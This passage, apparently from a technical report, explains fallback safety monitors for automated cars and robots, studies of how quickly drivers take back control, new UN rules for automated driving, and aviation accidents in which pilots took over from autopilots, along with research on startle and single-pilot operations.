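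A backup that can only stop the car restricts it more. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier safety system for automated cars that looks for obstacles the car's AI has missed and can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. It can guarantee detection only if an obstacle at distance x is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and software. A faster car needs more room to stop, so it has to detect obstacles from farther away, where only taller ones are certain to be seen. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a certain speed.

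Bansal and colleagues propose letting the AI try again before the backup takes over. If the AI's action breaks a safety rule, the safety system sends back the rule and requests another action. If the new action passes the same check, the car uses it; otherwise the backup takes over. The safety guarantee is unchanged because the car carries out only actions that have passed the check or the backup's own verified action.

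A system can also have several backups with different strengths. Jäger and colleagues gave their delivery robot a slow backup, which could recover from more states, and a fast one, which usually recovered sooner. In simulation, the slow backup alone had to take over when the robot was 0.41 m from its path on average. Having both backups raised this only slightly, to 0.44 m, and the combination caused problems on the real robot.

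### Errors in the model and the sensors

A proof about R applies to the engineers' model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. In the braking example, if the road is wet and the backup can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 60 m to stop. If the monitor still switches at 50 m, the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A sensor that overestimates the distance has a similar effect. Engineers can calculate R for the worst braking and the largest sensor error they expect, but this makes R smaller, so the monitor switches to the backup earlier.

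Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of model error by reversing the main controller's steering and recording how far the robot strayed. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor checked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot always stayed within the 1 m limit. With the same check, the real robot strayed by as much as 5.4 to 11.4 m, depending on the set-up. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays.

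Looking further ahead made the monitor switch to a backup sooner and left more room for these errors. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, looking ten steps ahead was enough. On the real robot, ten steps were enough for either backup alone, but the robot exceeded the 1 m limit three times, by up to 11 cm, when it could switch between them. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every set-up.

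The researchers then used a 12-step look-ahead on an urban track, with a neural network trained on human driving as the main controller. Over three runs, the robot strayed no more than 0.41 m from its path, and the backup intervened about once per run. They had found the look-ahead margin by trial, so the original proof did not cover it. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the equations so that a future proof can cover it.

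A monitor can also track uncertainty while the machine is running. In multi-robot simulations, Mehmood and colleagues calculated a region of possible positions for each robot and accepted a plan only if it was safe for the whole region. For seven robots this took about two milliseconds. The regions grew with time because the stored plan could not correct for errors, so longer plans were harder to verify.

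### Returning control to the main controller

If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is back inside R, a faulty main controller may push the machine straight out again. Rapid switching can wear out motors, and repeatedly alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, which is why the pendulum had thresholds of 1 and 0.1. Mehmood and colleagues' 2020 design returns control only if the main controller could not trigger another switch for several steps, even with the worst possible commands.

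These rules prevent rapid alternation but do not repair the main controller. If the fault persists, the machine will keep drifting towards the edge of R and coming back, which is safe but may accomplish nothing. Some systems therefore leave the backup in control until someone examines the problem or restarts the computer.

### Tasks without equations of motion

Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis both need equations that describe how the state changes. Even for physical machines, these equations rarely cover everything that matters. The equations of flight do not rule out a sharp pull-up beside a refuelling tanker, so the designers of Auto GCAS added a separate rule. Nesti and colleagues used distance and speed limits for the rover because equations that include every unsafe situation can be difficult to write, but such limits protect only against dangers that can be detected from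 the measured quantities.

Office and software tasks have no equations of motion, so no formula predicts whether a customer will act on a mistaken email or whether a colleague has already used a corrupted file. Engineers can still borrow a rule from Black-Box Simplex that allows a step only if a checked way back exists from the state it would produce. A program that edits a database can follow this rule by first saving a copy and testing that it restores correctly. A program that sends payments or emails often cannot, because the recipient may refuse to return the money or may already have read the message. Those steps have to be checked before they are taken, while the fallback can still prevent them.

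## How drivers take back control of a car

Nobody can calculate which situations a driver can recover from, so researchers test people. In a typical experiment, a volunteer watches a film or reads in a driving simulator while the simulated car drives itself. A few seconds before the car reaches something it can't handle, it signals the volunteer to take over.

These experiments matter most for Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away from the road but must take over on request. For example, a driver may be typing a message on a phone while the car travels along a motorway at 120 km/h. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane 233 m ahead, the car will hit it in seven seconds unless someone acts. Driving researchers often count the time budget up to the moment of collision, but stopping at 8 m/s² takes 69 m, so the driver must be braking within 4.9 seconds to stop in time.

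### From the alert to stable control

The driver first has to notice the car's request to take over, which may be a light on the dashboard, a sound or a vibration in the seat. A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a light. The driver then looks at the road, puts down the phone, and moves their hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request, especially when the arms had far to go.

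Meanwhile the driver has to work out what is in the lane, whether the next lane is free, and how fast the traffic behind is closing. Without this information, the driver can only guess whether to brake or steer. After the first movement of the wheel or pedal, the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre and settle the car at a suitable speed and position.

These stages overlap, and the driver's hands may reach the wheel before the driver understands the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes studies in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet ready across scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A sensor in the steering wheel can therefore detect that the driver is holding it, but not whether the driver knows what is ahead.

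Many researchers measure takeover time until the driver's first deliberate input, when the wheel turns by more than 2° or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. Others measure until the driver presses a button, so figures from different studies aren't always comparable.

Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car, for example how close it comes to a collision and how steadily it keeps its lane. Drivers can take over quickly but control the car badly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally busy reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. The measures of quality can also conflict. Braking abruptly may keep the car further from an obstacle, which improves one measure, but another counts it as a violent manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature and no agreed standard.

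### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, which describes variation between conditions rather than between individual drivers facing the same situation.

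To isolate causes, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Difference between the two conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
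| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a light alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies made this comparison.

Drivers with a longer time budget took longer to take over because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before touching the controls. Takeover time therefore depends on willingness as well as ability, and a slow response in a relaxed test doesn't show that the driver needed all that time. This may also be why age had no clear effect, even in a study that compared groups with average ages of 20 and 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may take over promptly out of caution.

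Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effects of several factors together. Its baseline case is a Level 3 driver in an urgent situation who hears an alert while doing a visual task with free hands, and who doesn't have to consider other road users. The model predicts that this driver takes over in 2.15 seconds on average, or 2.71 seconds if holding a device. For the driver in the lorry example, who is holding a phone and also has traffic to consider, the coefficients give an average of about 3.25 seconds, which leaves about 1.7 seconds before the last moment for braking.

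Car owners may take over more slowly on the road than these figures suggest. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had just had some practice. A driver whose car seldom hands back control is more like a first-time participant, who took a second longer. Bainbridge made the same point about operators of reliable plants.

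Simulators may distort the results too. Only five of the studies used real cars, and volunteers in a simulator have less reason to hurry because they can't be hurt. Liang and colleagues point to 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. They advise caution in applying simulator figures to the road.

### Why the average hides the danger

Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer. Crashes come from these slowest takeovers, and the average response time is a poor guide to how long they take.

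Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with such a tail, with a mean of 3.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. Liang and colleagues list almost the same two figures for young drivers who were reading when a low-urgency request arrived. Half of these drivers would take over within 3.2 seconds, but even with a time budget of 10 seconds, about 0.8% of takeovers would come too late. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each made one request a day, that would be about 80 late takeovers a day.

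The driver also needs time to manoeuvre after the first input. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least four seconds between taking over and reaching the system's limit to keep collisions below a preset rate. If the same holds here, drivers have only six of the ten seconds to take over, and about 9% would be too slow, about eleven times as many as if they had all ten.

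Small experiments are unlikely to capture the slowest takeovers. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants. If 0.8% of takeovers last longer than 10 seconds, an experiment that records one takeover from each of 20 people has an 85% chance of including none of them.

Some experiments also leave out the drivers who matter most, those who don't respond in time. Suppose 99% of drivers take 3.3 seconds on average and the other 1% have fallen asleep and take 30. The overall mean is still about 3.6 seconds. If the test ends after 10 seconds and the researchers drop everyone who hasn't responded, they will report a mean of 3.3 seconds and no late takeovers. Zhang and colleagues note that reported averages left out participants who never reacted, and they warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a safe time budget.

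### When the car no longer steers as it did

Drivers need some of those extra seconds because the car may respond to steering differently than it did when they handed over control. For a given angle of the front wheels, sideways acceleration rises with the square of the speed. A driver who switched on the automation at 60 km/h and takes over at 120 km/h could get up to four times the sideways acceleration from the same movement of the steering wheel. Tyre slip makes the increase smaller, but the driver's first correction may still be much too large.

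The automation can also hide a problem until it disengages. If it has been steering slightly left to counter a crosswind or a soft tyre, the car will drift to the right as soon as that correction ends. The driver then has to find the correct steering angle while dealing with whatever prompted the takeover request. The operator of the chemical plant with the sticking valve faced the same difficulty.

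Drivers usually adjust by making a movement, feeling how the car responds and correcting it. This takes several movements, so measuring only the time to the first movement can't show how long a driver needs to regain stable control. Researchers need to keep recording speed, lane position and steering until they settle.

### How long the warning should be

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, researchers recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take back control. Researchers have often used seven seconds for distracted drivers, although in one of the first experiments to test it, drivers had a poor grasp of their surroundings. The right figure also depends on speed. Researchers in one study judged seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

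These recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. For example, researchers who tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds recommended 15. Such results show that shorter warnings were worse, but not that the longest one was enough. In a study that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds, the researchers recommended 10 because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. In another study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

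Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed budget with one that adapts to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre. In the ten experiments with usable figures, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended budget left a buffer of 6 seconds. The buffer comes from the same recommendations, so it has the same weakness. It is also an average, so a driver who took six seconds to respond to a fixed budget of 8.65 seconds would have only 2.65 seconds left.

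An adaptive budget would help that driver only if the car could predict the slow response. The car could use its own sensors to judge how complex the traffic is, and others to check whether the driver's hands and feet are near the controls. Cameras can track where the driver is looking, but Liang and colleagues are inconsistent about how well this works. They call visual attention a deployment-ready predictor in their text but list it as "emerging" in their table of sensors.

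Warning a driver too early may also cause problems. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and go back to the phone. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as warning time increases, reach a peak and then slowly decline, and they call for experiments to measure this curve.

### Whether the handback can be made safe

The most direct way to help drivers take back control is to warn them earlier. If automation ends at a known motorway exit, the car can use its map to alert the driver minutes ahead. Unexpected obstacles are harder, because to give ten seconds' warning at 130 km/h, the car must recognise the obstacle from 361 m away. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, so that one car can warn those behind it. They are less hopeful about new kinds of alert, and would rather see drivers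 trained and ready.

Driver monitoring can keep drivers in a state where a takeover is likely to succeed. A car can end automated mode if the driver's eyes stay closed, and it can limit what the driver does while automated mode is on. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29. They advise against handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover request is possible and suggest a mounted display instead. A camera can detect whether the driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver has understood what is happening there.

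Another option is shared control, in which the car gradually reduces its steering or braking as the driver takes over. This can soften the driver's first correction if it is too large. It works only if the car can still control itself, and if the car has misread the road, its help will push the driver in the wrong direction.

The case for removing the driver's role starts with drivers who never respond. No alert will wake every sleeping driver in time, so the car needs a way to make itself safe without them. Once it has one, the driver may add little safety and could do harm by interrupting a manoeuvre that would have worked. In the lorry example, a car that has recognised the obstacle at 233 m needs only 69 m to brake, so there is no benefit in handing the task to a driver who is using a phone.

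The driver is more useful when the car has lost a sensor or can't identify what is ahead, but must then understand an unusual scene quickly and with little help. Whether the driver should take over depends on whether the result is likely to be better than what the car would do alone. A person who has had 30 seconds to look around might steer past an obstruction that would leave the car stuck. With three seconds, a controlled stop may be better.

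A car without a driver to take over needs brakes, steering and sensors that keep working after a fault. Someone still has to help it if it stops in a bad place, which is why robotaxi companies employ remote assistants. Keeping the driver creates a legal problem. Liang and colleagues point out that if a warning was too short, the system's design may have caused the crash even though the driver was nominally responsible.

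### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, set detailed technical requirements for some Level 3 cars, as Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* explains. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself. German law allows Level 3 driving only if the driver can take back control at any time, and has a separate framework for driverless Level 4 vehicles, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

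On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader pair of rules, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that they cover Levels 3 to 5. The rules divide automated driving features into two kinds, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle cybersecurity company. An "ADSF-1" feature needs a fallback user, who must take over when the car signals them to, while an "ADSF-2" feature works without one. With ADSF-1, the car must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is unavailable or doesn't respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

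This settles part of the dispute over the driver's role, because even a car that relies on a fallback user must have a fallback of its own. Manufacturers must still show that the arrangement works. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, evidence and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. Each manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told the US road safety agency, NHTSA, that this benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it.

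A mitigated risk condition may also be less safe than it sounds. SAE International noted in April that the text didn't require manufacturers to report cars that reached this condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a success. SAE also proposed guidance requiring both kinds of feature to aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the conditions they can handle (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

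UN Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will become binding at the end of January 2027 on the countries that apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new framework would take effect in roughly a month, but the six-month objection period rules that out for Regulation 185.

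Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for national rules. The United States, Canada and China take part in this second system, and each must decide how to put the template into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't do so gives the forum its reason in writing. China has already published its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 3 car to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over.

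Better records could show how often drivers fail to respond. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require that incident reports state whether the car had requested a takeover or begun a minimal risk condition. It also asked for the distance driven under automation, since crash counts mean little without it. To calculate fallback coverage, regulators would also need to know how many takeover requests drivers handled without incident.

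### The withdrawal of Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew their Level 3 systems in 2026, while these rules were moving towards adoption. The companies cited cost and weak demand. Some commentators think the deeper problem is that it is hard to hand control back to a distracted driver.

The companies' reasons don't confirm that view. A manufacturer may drop a system that works well because too few people buy it, and cost and demand don't show how often drivers failed to take over. Still, the handback could have raised the cost and reduced demand. A Level 3 car needs equipment to stop itself when nobody responds, which adds to its price, and a buyer who pays for it still has to stay awake and ready to drive.

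Without Level 3, a driver who wants more automation may end up with a more capable Level 2 car. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that allow Level 2 systems to do more. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European road safety group ETSC, criticises the change as allowing risky technology. A Level 2 driver may have to take over without any request from the car. The model by Zhang and colleagues predicts faster takeovers at Level 2, with a mean of 1.62 seconds instead of 2.15, but participants in those experiments were responsible for watching the road. A driver's attention may fade on a long, uneventful drive, as Bainbridge warned.

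## How pilots cope with the states automation leaves

An autopilot can hide a growing problem by correcting for it, as the chemical plant's controller did with the sticking valve. Once the autopilot reaches the limit of its controls, the aircraft starts to turn or roll, and a pilot who takes over then has an aircraft far out of balance. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the force growing and probably dealt with it much earlier.

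An autopilot can also disconnect abruptly when it loses a measurement it needs. The aircraft may still be close to balance, but the pilots have to take over without warning and with instruments they can't fully trust.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later, it failed completely. In its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the flight recorder to reconstruct what happened next.

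The aircraft tended to turn and roll right because it had more thrust on the left. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder on the tail fin, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel left, by up to 22.9°, to roll the aircraft back.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
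| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For the first minute and a half of this sequence, the wings stayed almost level while the autopilot used up its remaining control. The heading changed by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. The wheel's position was the one clear sign of trouble, but the captain did not have his hands on it and did not normally look at it when he checked the instruments.

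The captain was watching the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, without realising how far the aircraft had banked. It rolled onto its back and dived into cloud with its nose 68° below the horizon, losing more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots saw their attitude displays swing round and wrongly concluded that the instruments had failed. The flight engineer thought the other three engines had failed too, but they were running at or near idle.

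The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. The captain could then see the real horizon, and he levelled off at about 9,500 feet. The dive and recovery had torn off parts of the tail, but all 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

The crew had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between the start of the uneven thrust and the captain taking over. They knew they had lost an engine, which the NTSB did not consider an immediate danger in cruise. According to the captain's training manual, pilots should apply rudder until the wheel is roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot while holding the controls firmly. He had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training. But neither the airline nor the major US airlines' simulator courses for similar aircraft taught recovery from extreme attitudes.

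The investigators thought distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot explained the captain's actions better than fatigue, although it was past two in the morning in Taipei, where the flight had begun. A simple alert might have helped, since a warning when the wheel reached 20° would have given the captain nearly 50 seconds to react before the aircraft began to bank right.

### Air France 447

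The pilots of Air France 447 took over an aircraft that was much easier to fly. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet in darkness and slight turbulence, according to FlightGlobal. The captain had left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings inconsistent. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), these readings disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to a backup mode, alternate law, which has fewer automatic protections.

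The nose had dropped by about 2° and the aircraft had begun to roll right. The pilot flying moved the controls almost from stop to stop to correct the roll and pulled the nose up to 11° within ten seconds. The French investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed these excessive movements to startle and emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection.

The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. To recover from a stall, pilots must lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew took no recovery action. According to AeroSafety World (2012), they may have thought the warnings were false, or mistaken the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228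 people on board.

When the automation handed back control, the aircraft needed only small corrections. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which pilots fly by nose angle and engine thrust instead of the speed reading. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Their first control inputs took the aircraft outside its safe range in less than a minute, before the captain got back. They had several miles of height in which to recover from the stall, at least in its early stages, but they did not recognise it. The China Airlines captain had regained control when he saw the horizon, which the Air France pilots, at night over the ocean, probably could not see.

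### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. The sensor measured the angle at which air met the aircraft, and the NTSB found that a bird had most likely broken off its vane. Software called MCAS used only this sensor's reading to determine whether the nose was too high. The Ethiopian investigators listed this reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

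MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this four times during the flight, according to AirInsight. The Seattle Times reports that the stabiliser at one point stood at 0.4 on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down and 4.7 is level flight. The newspaper also reports that about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing's guidance advised.

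Cutting the power stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted. It also disabled the electric switches that could have moved the stabiliser back, so the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators concluded nobody could turn this wheel above 220 knots if the stabiliser was 2.5° or more out of position. The force of the air on the tail rises roughly with the square of the speed, so it doubles between 220 and 310 knots. Pulling on the control columns took more strength than the two pilots had. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again, into a dive that killed all 157 people on board.

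Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. The NTSB argued that the procedures available at the time would have let them recover, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The Ethiopian investigators put more weight on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and deal with it. After MCAS contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's written instructions but had not required formal training.

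Recovery was probably possible at first, because the pilots could have used the electric switches to level the stabiliser before cutting its power. Once the power was off and the aircraft was flying fast, their remaining controls could barely move the stabiliser, if at all. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* points out that the preliminary report did not settle whether the crew did not know about the hand wheel or could not turn it at that speed.

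The remedies for these accidents differ. The Air France crew had working controls but needed to recognise the stall, so clearer displays and better training might have saved them. The Ethiopian crew could have understood the problem fully and still lacked the strength to move the stabiliser at high speed with the motor off. The aircraft had left their recoverable set, as the term was used earlier for rule-based controllers, and only a change to its design or an earlier response could have prevented that.

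### Emergencies that pilots don't expect

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but they usually know which ones are coming, so they rehearse the response without having to recognise the problem first. Casner, Geven and Williams examined the effect of this in a 2013 experiment, described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Each of 18 airline pilots faced three abnormal events from standard training, including a stall, in both the familiar form and a less predictable one.

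The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the events took their familiar form, so they knew the procedures. When the events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Landman and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that airline pilots followed the recommended stall recovery less closely when the stall surprised them.

Psychologists distinguish surprise from startle. Surprise is the reaction to something that doesn't fit a person's expectations, and it lasts until they have made sense of it. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang, that causes stress and a racing heart. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two reactions in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*.

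Twenty-six professional pilots each flew a simulated twin-propeller aircraft alone through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a screen that went black. While flying, they listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd ones and twice for even ones. Slower clicking meant they had less attention to spare. After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

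Each extra point on the startle rating was associated with a delay of 49 milliseconds, while surprise had no significant effect of its own. The difficulty of flying mattered more. After allowing for startle and surprise, an engine failure was associated with a delay of 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off. In the same model, going from the lowest startle rating to the highest would add only 196 milliseconds. Accuracy on the number task also dropped by about 25 percentage points in the engine failure. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

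The experiment probably understates the effect of startle in a real emergency, because the pilots knew they were safe. It also measured their spare attention, not how well they flew. The more surprising scenarios tended to produce longer delays, so the results do not show that surprise is harmless. With only eight scenarios, Chen and colleagues could not tell how much of the added delay came from surprise and how much from other differences between the scenarios.

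The effects of startle can last as long as the time pilots have to respond. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites experiments in which a startling noise slowed simple reactions for one to three seconds and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. The Air France pilots left their aircraft's safe range within a minute. If startle slowed their thinking for as long as in those experiments, they had little or no time to think clearly before the situation became much worse.

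Simulator training can include more unexpected events. In one trial, pilots who had practised unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with a new, unexpected problem than those who had practised predictable ones. The two groups were about equally surprised, so the training seems to have improved what pilots did while surprised. The China Airlines captain never received training in recovering from extreme attitudes. European and US regulators now include startle and surprise in their rules on that training.

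### The takeovers that succeed

Accident reports make pilots seem to fail more often than they do, because investigators rarely write at length about a problem that ended in a normal landing. Suppose crews recover 9,990 of 10,000 difficult handbacks and the other ten end in crashes. Someone who read only the crash reports would think pilots nearly always fail, although they succeed 99.9% of the time.

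The engine that failed on the China Airlines 747 had also lost power at 41,000 feet four days before the accident and at 43,000 feet the day before it. Both times the crew descended, restarted the engine at 30,000 feet or below, and completed the flight. The accident crew tried to restart it at 41,000 feet, though the limit for a restart was 30,000 feet. In the MCAS case, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. They switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with an extra pilot in the cockpit to help.

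These flights show that crews could recover from both faults, but they are too few to give a success rate. To calculate one, airlines would have to count every serious malfunction and unexpected disconnection, including those pilots dealt with in seconds, and record how difficult each one was. Most disconnections probably happen in calm conditions with the aircraft in balance, so the overall success rate could be very high even if pilots often failed in rare states like those in these accidents.

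### One pilot at the controls and another asleep

Aircraft manufacturers want airlines to be able to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. The waking pilot would be the fallback for the autopilot, and the sleeping pilot would be the fallback for both. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, asked Dutch and German aerospace research centres whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate it would be.

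One of the project's experiments tested how pilots make decisions alone. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator, each for two flights. A passenger became increasingly ill on one flight, and two hydraulic systems failed on the other. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" in a briefing room or coffee bar. When the first officer called for help, the captain returned in about two minutes but could not take part for 15 minutes, the time allowed for waking up fully.

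Working alone, the first officers carried out all the immediate steps for the hydraulic failure, but they had more trouble deciding where to land. In 8 of the 18 flights, they diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and in 4 of those the crew later changed the airport. One first officer had chosen Lisbon despite a published notice that meant landing with a strong tailwind. Waiting could also be a mistake. Another first officer kept flying towards Iceland with both hydraulic systems failing, which took the aircraft further from the alternatives in Britain.

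Some of these problems came from the rules of the experiment. Several pilots thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit in the cockpit for 15 minutes during an emergency without helping. The captains had not been asleep, so the flights tested the effects of separation and delay but not drowsiness.

A second experiment did let pilots sleep. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had five crews arrive at an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours' sleep. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer early because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire a few minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire about an hour after the first officer had woken as planned.

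The crews with a newly woken pilot did the urgent steps about as fast as the others. On average they pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 for the others, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. But one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs with nobody to check his work. The experiment had too few crews to show that relying on a newly woken pilot is safe. It also mainly measured speed, which grogginess generally affects less than accuracy, and the pilots whose sleep the researchers recorded had woken from light sleep.

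The pilot who stays awake may be in poor condition too. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One captain suggested the pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up. The experiment had no comparison flight with both pilots on duty throughout, so some of this fatigue may have come from the early start and long session.

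The short time available to respond is a harder problem. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on an oxygen mask. If the pilot at the controls falls ill, a person or instrument must first detect it. In an older simulator study, a second pilot sitting alongside took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. They suggest that cabin crew could check on the pilot regularly, but a check every 15 minutes might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

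The plan depends on an autopilot that keeps flying the aircraft until the resting pilot is ready. A fault like the one on Air France 447 would be a common-cause failure because it would disconnect the autopilot just when the lone pilot most needed it. Several pilots in the A350 experiment named unreliable airspeed as a critical case, but they thought it very unlikely on that aircraft because the A350 has several independent ways to calculate its speed.

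Rutten and colleagues did not find that flying with a lone pilot would be unsafe in every case. They could not judge how well the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them details. EASA has moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, and is working on requirements for cockpits that monitor whether pilots are alert.

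## Whether people keep the skills they need to take over

A person who takes over from an automated system may do the job worse than people did before the system arrived. They may have lost the skill through lack of practice, or never learned it. They may also still have the skill but try less hard because they are used to having help.

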